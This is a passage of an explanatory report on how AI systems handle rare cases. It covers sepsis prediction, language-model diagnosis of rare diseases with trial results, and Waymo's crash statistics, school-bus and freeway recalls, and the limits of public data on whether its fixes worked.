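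Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version replaces the formula with a set of decision trees trained on local data and uses a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. These are clearly better than the earlier range, although the hospitals and definitions differ.

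The study also found that the model raised many alerts and that most were unhelpful, as expected for an uncommon condition. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them and 10% of the rest. It would raise 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence repeated alerts.

Local training gives a model fewer examples of unusual patients. If a certain kind of patient turns up once a year at each of 300 hospitals, a shared model could learn from 300 examples a year, while each local model gets one. A high AUC can also come partly from patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The model's inputs include medication, and an order for antibiotics may reveal the diagnosis, much as a chest drain does.

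### Current models on rare diseases

Language models have recently matched or beaten specialists in some tests on rare diseases. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026) describes DeepRare, in which language models use more than 40 tools and databases. On 163 cases, its first diagnosis was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% for physicians, according to LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection*. *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases* reports that the five physicians were rare-disease specialists with at least ten years' experience. With 163 cases, the margin of error on DeepRare's score alone is about seven percentage points. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) notes that the system needs little training data because it looks up information, but that its clinical impact is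 unproven.

General chatbots also do well on written cases. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each correctly diagnosed 36 of 40 rare bone and joint diseases in a questionnaire with one case per disease. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians in a simulation, but the cases were complex rather than specifically rare.

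Real hospital records are harder to diagnose from than published case reports because they mix the important symptoms with everything else. A case report has already been sorted by someone who knows the answer. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested leading language models on the records of 145 hospital patients and found that the models did poorly. It argues that earlier tests relied on idealised case reports.

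Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, found a similar drop for DeepRare. At one Beijing hospital, it trailed their own model, RaDaR, by 35 percentage points. They attribute much of the gap to DeepRare's use of standard symptom terms, which can leave out details in the original notes. When they gave RaDaR only such terms, its accuracy fell from 67% to 35%.

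A randomised trial outside routine care also tested whether RaDaR helps physicians. Of 84 physicians, 76 completed it, each diagnosing five cases. Those with RaDaR and internet search were right 49% of the time, compared with 28% for those with internet search alone. But physicians with RaDaR were highly confident in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% in the other group. That is about 33 confident mistakes per 100 cases with RaDaR and 20 without it. A confident mistake may be worse than an uncertain one, because the physician has less reason to order another test.

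Chen and colleagues trained RaDaR on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones, which they generated from databases that list the symptoms of each disease. In an experiment with a smaller model, adding the synthetic cases raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on diseases that had no real case in the training data. Increasing the number of synthetic cases per disease from 1 to 30 raised overall accuracy by about a third.

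Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital gave OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) reports that the model's suggestions led to confirmed diagnoses in 18 cases (4.8%). Seven of those patients had already been diagnosed elsewhere, but the records the team reviewed did not include the diagnosis. The other 11 are a real gain because earlier reviews had not solved them. The researchers did not measure how much time experts spent on wrong suggestions, and OpenAI stresses that the study does not support using the model to diagnose patients in practice.

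The Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario uses an algorithm called ThinkRare to flag the records of children who may have a rare disease, according to Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR. Doctors then decide on further tests.

### Why medical data run out

Medical AI developers can't get more examples of a rare disease at will, as a driving company can by driving further or staging a rare hazard. A condition that affects one person in a million has about 8,000 patients in the world, most of whom are in no research database. One of the Boston patients, who waited nearly 20 years for a diagnosis, has a muscle disease with only 60 published cases, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026). Developers can generate synthetic cases only for diseases that someone has already described, so Chen and colleagues had to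 leave out nearly 2,000 diseases that had no usable description.

The labels are also uncertain. For part of the CXR-LT test, two radiologists independently judged 159 X-rays and disagreed on 53. Labelling errors do the most damage to rare findings. If a finding is present in one X-ray in 1,000 and labellers wrongly mark 1% of the others as positive, about ten of every eleven positive labels are false, and a model that memorises the positive examples will mostly memorise errors.

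Pooling records from many hospitals would help, but privacy rules restrict it. Chen and colleagues could not publish the hospital records they used for testing, and the CXR-LT organisers switched image sources in 2026 partly because access to an earlier collection had become restricted. One response is to bring the model to the data, and RaDaR is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. This protects patients' records but does not by itself combine what different hospitals have learned.

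Feedback is slow as well. Patients with rare diseases wait an average of 6.2 years for a confirmed diagnosis, and about half never get a clear genetic one. Until a patient is diagnosed, the record shows the missed disease as a correct negative, and retraining on that record would reinforce the error. Tests that use only confirmed diagnoses leave out undiagnosed patients, who may be the hardest to diagnose. Even with a predetermined change control plan, a maker can correct a miss only after hearing about it. If another hospital makes the diagnosis, as happened with seven of the Boston patients, the news may never reach the place where the system missed the disease.

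## Robotaxis: the crash record and the recurring failures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But in 2025 and 2026 the cars drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and kept doing so after software updates meant to prevent it.

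### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo's summary reports 94.82% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 55 crashes. This implies about 58 crashes for human drivers (55 / 0.9482) and about 3 for Waymo. The figures for individual cities imply one Waymo crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

For a count of three, the exact Poisson interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, or a reduction of 85% to 99%.

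The same calculation works for two earlier sets of results that Waymo published, one covering data through December 2025 and the other, in Waymo (2026), covering data through March 2026.

| Miles counted to | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 38 | 3 | 92% |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | 50 | 3 | 94% |
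| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The percentage rose because the cars drove another 100 million miles without adding to their count of serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 20 more over that distance. The latest count could still rise, because Waymo classifies serious crashes from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it does not have the report by publication.

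Estimates for less severe crashes are more precise because those crashes are more common. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, compared with 1,024 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 82% (interval roughly 79% to 85%). The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include cases in which a human driver hit a robotaxi from behind.

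### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on surface streets, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

The comparison also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. The human rate is one crashed vehicle per 100 miles, the same as for a robotaxi that hits something after 100 miles. Counting one crash in 200 miles would make the human drivers look twice as safe as the robotaxi.

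An estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers to account for them. It makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably biases those two comparisons slightly against its own cars.

The benchmark adjusts for place but not for time of day. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles then than human drivers do, and too high if they drive a smaller share. None of the cities has much snow. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them for a comparison, so the record doesn't cover the roads where its cars entered closed lanes.

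### Objections and replies

The human average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or in old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo defends this comparison by saying it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are. It also cites a study that the insurer Swiss Re did in collaboration with Waymo, which compared 25 million driverless miles with the record of people driving newer cars. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. The study addresses the concern about old cars better than the one about drunk drivers, because some people who drive newer cars also drive drunk.

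Robotaxis travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including people outside its cars. It adds that the reduction is also 82% for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

Waymo has an interest in the result when it assesses its own safety. But US law requires it to report these crashes, anyone can download the data, and journals have reviewed the method. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan whom Waymo quotes, said that the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions.

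Deaths are still too rare to compare with the rate for human drivers, and Waymo does not report them separately. Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show a death rate as low as that of human drivers.

The objection most relevant to rare cases is that Waymo's total combines miles from many software versions. Waymo combines them because separating the versions would leave too few crashes in each group. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if a dangerous behaviour is new, the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict safety around school buses. In response to the general objection, Waymo says it evaluates each new version separately before release, but the school-bus incidents show that this evaluation can miss dangerous behaviour.

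### A new version that drove past school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. Drivers must stop until the signals end.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. News coverage led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to open an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about 2 million a week. Investigators thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

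Waymo gave its own account in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, which can be a software update. Waymo's cars already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software version dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

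Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with this version, which makes it an update regression. The 100 million miles driven before August could not have revealed it, because the old feature had not yet been combined with the new predictions.

According to the filing, the first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October, the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritized staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

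In Austin, the school district was already counting violations with cameras on its buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo told the district on 5 November that the updates were in place, and the district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since. Some of the cars involved may not have had the updates yet, because the rollout took until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m., but Waymo refused.

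Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and said its recent updates were sufficient. Waymo filed the recall five days later for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove.

Early that month, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different makers for four hours of tests with two robotaxis. Waymo told The Independent that it had collected data on various light patterns and conditions (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*). The district's transport director said two or three more violations still followed the tests. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year.

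### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The best-documented violation after the update had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin met a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

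The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed, five of them with human drivers.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigators' findings. The NTSB established that the assistant gave a wrong answer but has not yet determined the probable cause. The final report may also look at why the software needed help, what the assistant could see on screen, and why one mistaken word was enough to make the car pass an extended stop arm.

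Referring a doubtful case to a person works only if the person is more reliable than the car's cautious default. Suppose the fleet refers 1,000 stopped school buses a week, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in one case in 200. That would produce five violations a week, even though every car had stopped correctly. More driving data would not reduce that number unless it made the software confident enough to stop referring these cases. A fixed rule that kept the car waiting for any bus that might have its signals on would reduce it, but cars would then sometimes block traffic behind a parked bus.

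The 95% reduction reflects the whole service, including its remote human helpers and its limits on where and when cars drive, not the learned model alone.

### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents.

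Most of the incidents came after the update, so violations continued, but the update may still have reduced their rate. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix, at around 2 million miles a week, or 18 million miles. If the later incidents come from the 16 weeks after the fix, at an average of 3 million miles a week, that period covers 48 million miles. On those figures, about 73% of the incidents would fall in the later period if the update had changed nothing, and 57% if it had halved the rate per mile.

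Waymo's January claim of a "material improvement" and NHTSA's finding could both be true. Halving the rate, for example, would be a material improvement but still a poor result for a remedy meant to remove the fault.

Waymo also says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). How much this shows depends on how many stopped school buses its cars have met. The only public figure comes from Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said in a January statement that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). If the fleet met 2,000 buses with their signals on each week for 24 school weeks, it would have had 48,000 encounters. If none involved a violation, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about one in 16,000.

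However, a failure can lead to a citation only if a camera or a witness catches it. If only one failure in ten leads to a citation, the limit weakens to one in 1,600. Peña's "encounters" may also include moving buses, which don't test for this fault. The months without a citation are encouraging and may mean that later updates fixed the fault after the first one didn't, but outsiders cannot tell which change made the difference.

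Koopman counts two failed fixes and roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers around school buses, but does not show the calculation. Austin's school district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 are 0.7% of that. How its cars compare with other drivers depends on their share of the vehicles that met stopped buses. If that share was 0.7%, they did about as badly as everyone else, and if it was 0.07%, they were ten times worse. Waymo says that it wants its cars to do better than human drivers around school buses, but it has not published the share.

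None of these violations appears in the crash comparison, because no collision resulted. Twenty-four passes without a collision are, by themselves, compatible with a collision risk of up to 12% per pass. The true risk must be far lower, since at 12% the 7,000 illegal passes in Austin would cause more than 800 collisions a year. A fault like this could persist for a long time before it appeared in injury counts.

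### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have also driven into freeway construction zones, in three sets of incidents. Its July filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes the first two. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

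Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated them between 16 and 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote assistants to help. It began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

The failure recurred in the autumn, with at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November listed in the next recall filing (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 6 November, Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three of its cars entered freeway lanes marked as closed by cones.

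The three entries after the update are good evidence that it did not solve the problem, but only weak evidence that it made matters worse. Eight incidents in 37 days is a rate of about 0.65 per three days, and at that rate chance would produce three or more in three days only about 3% of the time. However, that calculation treats the incidents as independent, and they may not be, because all the cars share the same software and may have met the same closure, as the seven in May probably did.

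The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the repeated entries into construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, it filed a recall for 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. The company reported no collisions or injuries.

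This recall has no final remedy yet. For now, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways, which makes for longer trips.

The failures involve the cars' priorities as well as recognition. In the July filing, Waymo gave two possible causes for the May entries: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the school-bus fault, a car registered that it should wait for the bus but gave more weight to getting out of its way. Clearing the road for a bus and steering away from a hazard are usually right, but each becomes wrong in an uncommon situation, as with the road worker's stop sign.

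More recordings of cones and stop arms would help a car that fails to detect them, but would help less if the car detects them and prioritizes another goal, unless the training also taught it which goal should take priority.

### Floods and police signals

Waymo filed two other recalls in 2026 for uncommon situations. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company explained that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a lane too flooded to cross. The cars had detected the water, so the fault was again partly in how they responded to what they detected. By 20 April, Waymo had applied tighter weather limits and new maps to every affected car. The company was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

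Waymo filed the other recall on the same day as its second one for closed lanes. It covered cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed this fault with an update before filing.

| Fault | Recall filed | Vehicles | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on at a stopped school bus | December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update in November 2025 |
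| Slows but does not stop for a flooded lane | May 2026 | 3,791 | Weather limits and new maps first, permanent remedy to follow |
| Enters freeway construction zones | July 2026 | 3,871 | Software update in June 2026 |
| Enters closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving, remedy in development |
| Does not stay stopped for police hand signals | November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update before the filing |

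The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety by itself, because a company that looks hard for faults and reports them early will file more recalls than one that does neither. Faults that recur after an attempted fix are more informative. Waymo judged that updates had fixed how its cars handled school buses and closed lanes, but further incidents showed that they had not.

Koopman asks how anyone can trust the next announcement of a fix. Part of the answer, based on the testing described earlier, is to state in advance how many encounters the new version must complete without a failure. By that standard, the three days between the closed-lane update and the next incidents were far too short to show that the fix worked, while the school-bus update could be tested on thousands of encounters a week. Waymo has not published a target for either update.

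### Miles as a measure of progress

Tesla has treated miles driven as the main requirement for removing the human driver. In its 2016 master plan, the company expected regulators worldwide to require about 6 billion miles of driving before they approved self-driving cars. In January 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, estimated that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because real roads present so many rare complications.

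Ten billion miles is 37 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026, so Waymo's crash record suggests that a company can get well below the human crash rate on city streets with far fewer miles. But the two companies' miles are hard to compare. Tesla gathers most of its data from customers' cars with a person in the driver's seat, who can take over before a mistake has consequences. Waymo also tests in simulation, uses laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, and limits its service to areas it has mapped.

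Musk's argument has force for very rare hazards, because driving more miles brings more of them into the data. A hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles should appear about 100 times in 10 billion miles, compared with two or three times in Waymo's 271 million.

Waymo's cars met stopped school buses fairly often. If they met 2,000 a week while driving 4 million miles, they met one every 2,000 miles. The fleet had plenty of examples before August 2025, but the fault still appeared because a change to one part of the software affected how another part behaved. Construction zones on freeways are also common. In both cases, a lack of miles was probably not the main obstacle. Waymo had to notice the failures, find their causes and test each new version on the same scenes, and the later incidents suggest that at least one of these steps went wrong.

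Any fault that remains also causes more violations as the fleet drives more. Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week in October 2025 and more than 4 million by June 2026. If the rate of violations per mile stays constant, doubling the mileage doubles the number of violations a week, so Waymo has to halve the rate to keep that number steady.

### What outsiders cannot see

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, what caused each incident, which software version was running, and what part remote assistants played (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked for every relevant change to the system since March 2020. An outside researcher would need roughly these facts to judge the fix, and most of them are still not public.

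Nobody outside the company and the regulator can calculate a failure rate without knowing the number of encounters. They would also need the causes of the violations to separate those due to the original fault from those due to a remote assistant's mistake or some third problem. The NTSB's account of 12 January covers only one incident. The software update may have worked well if most of the later violations had human causes, but it did not if most came from the software.

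The recall filings also leave out how Waymo improved the behaviours they list, such as recognising construction zones or staying still for a bus. Engineers may have collected more examples, retrained a network, given some examples more weight or written a fixed rule. The scaling study by Baniodeh and colleagues showed that Waymo's test models fail less often overall with more data and computation. No public evidence connects those results to school buses or cones, so the record of the largest robotaxi fleet cannot show how much additional training data reduced either failure.

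The number of known violations depends on how they are detected. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) lists 19 documented violations in Austin, which has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, compared with six in Atlanta, where Koopman says that reports depend on people who happen to see a robotaxi pass a school bus. Waymo's sensors record every encounter with a school bus in both cities.
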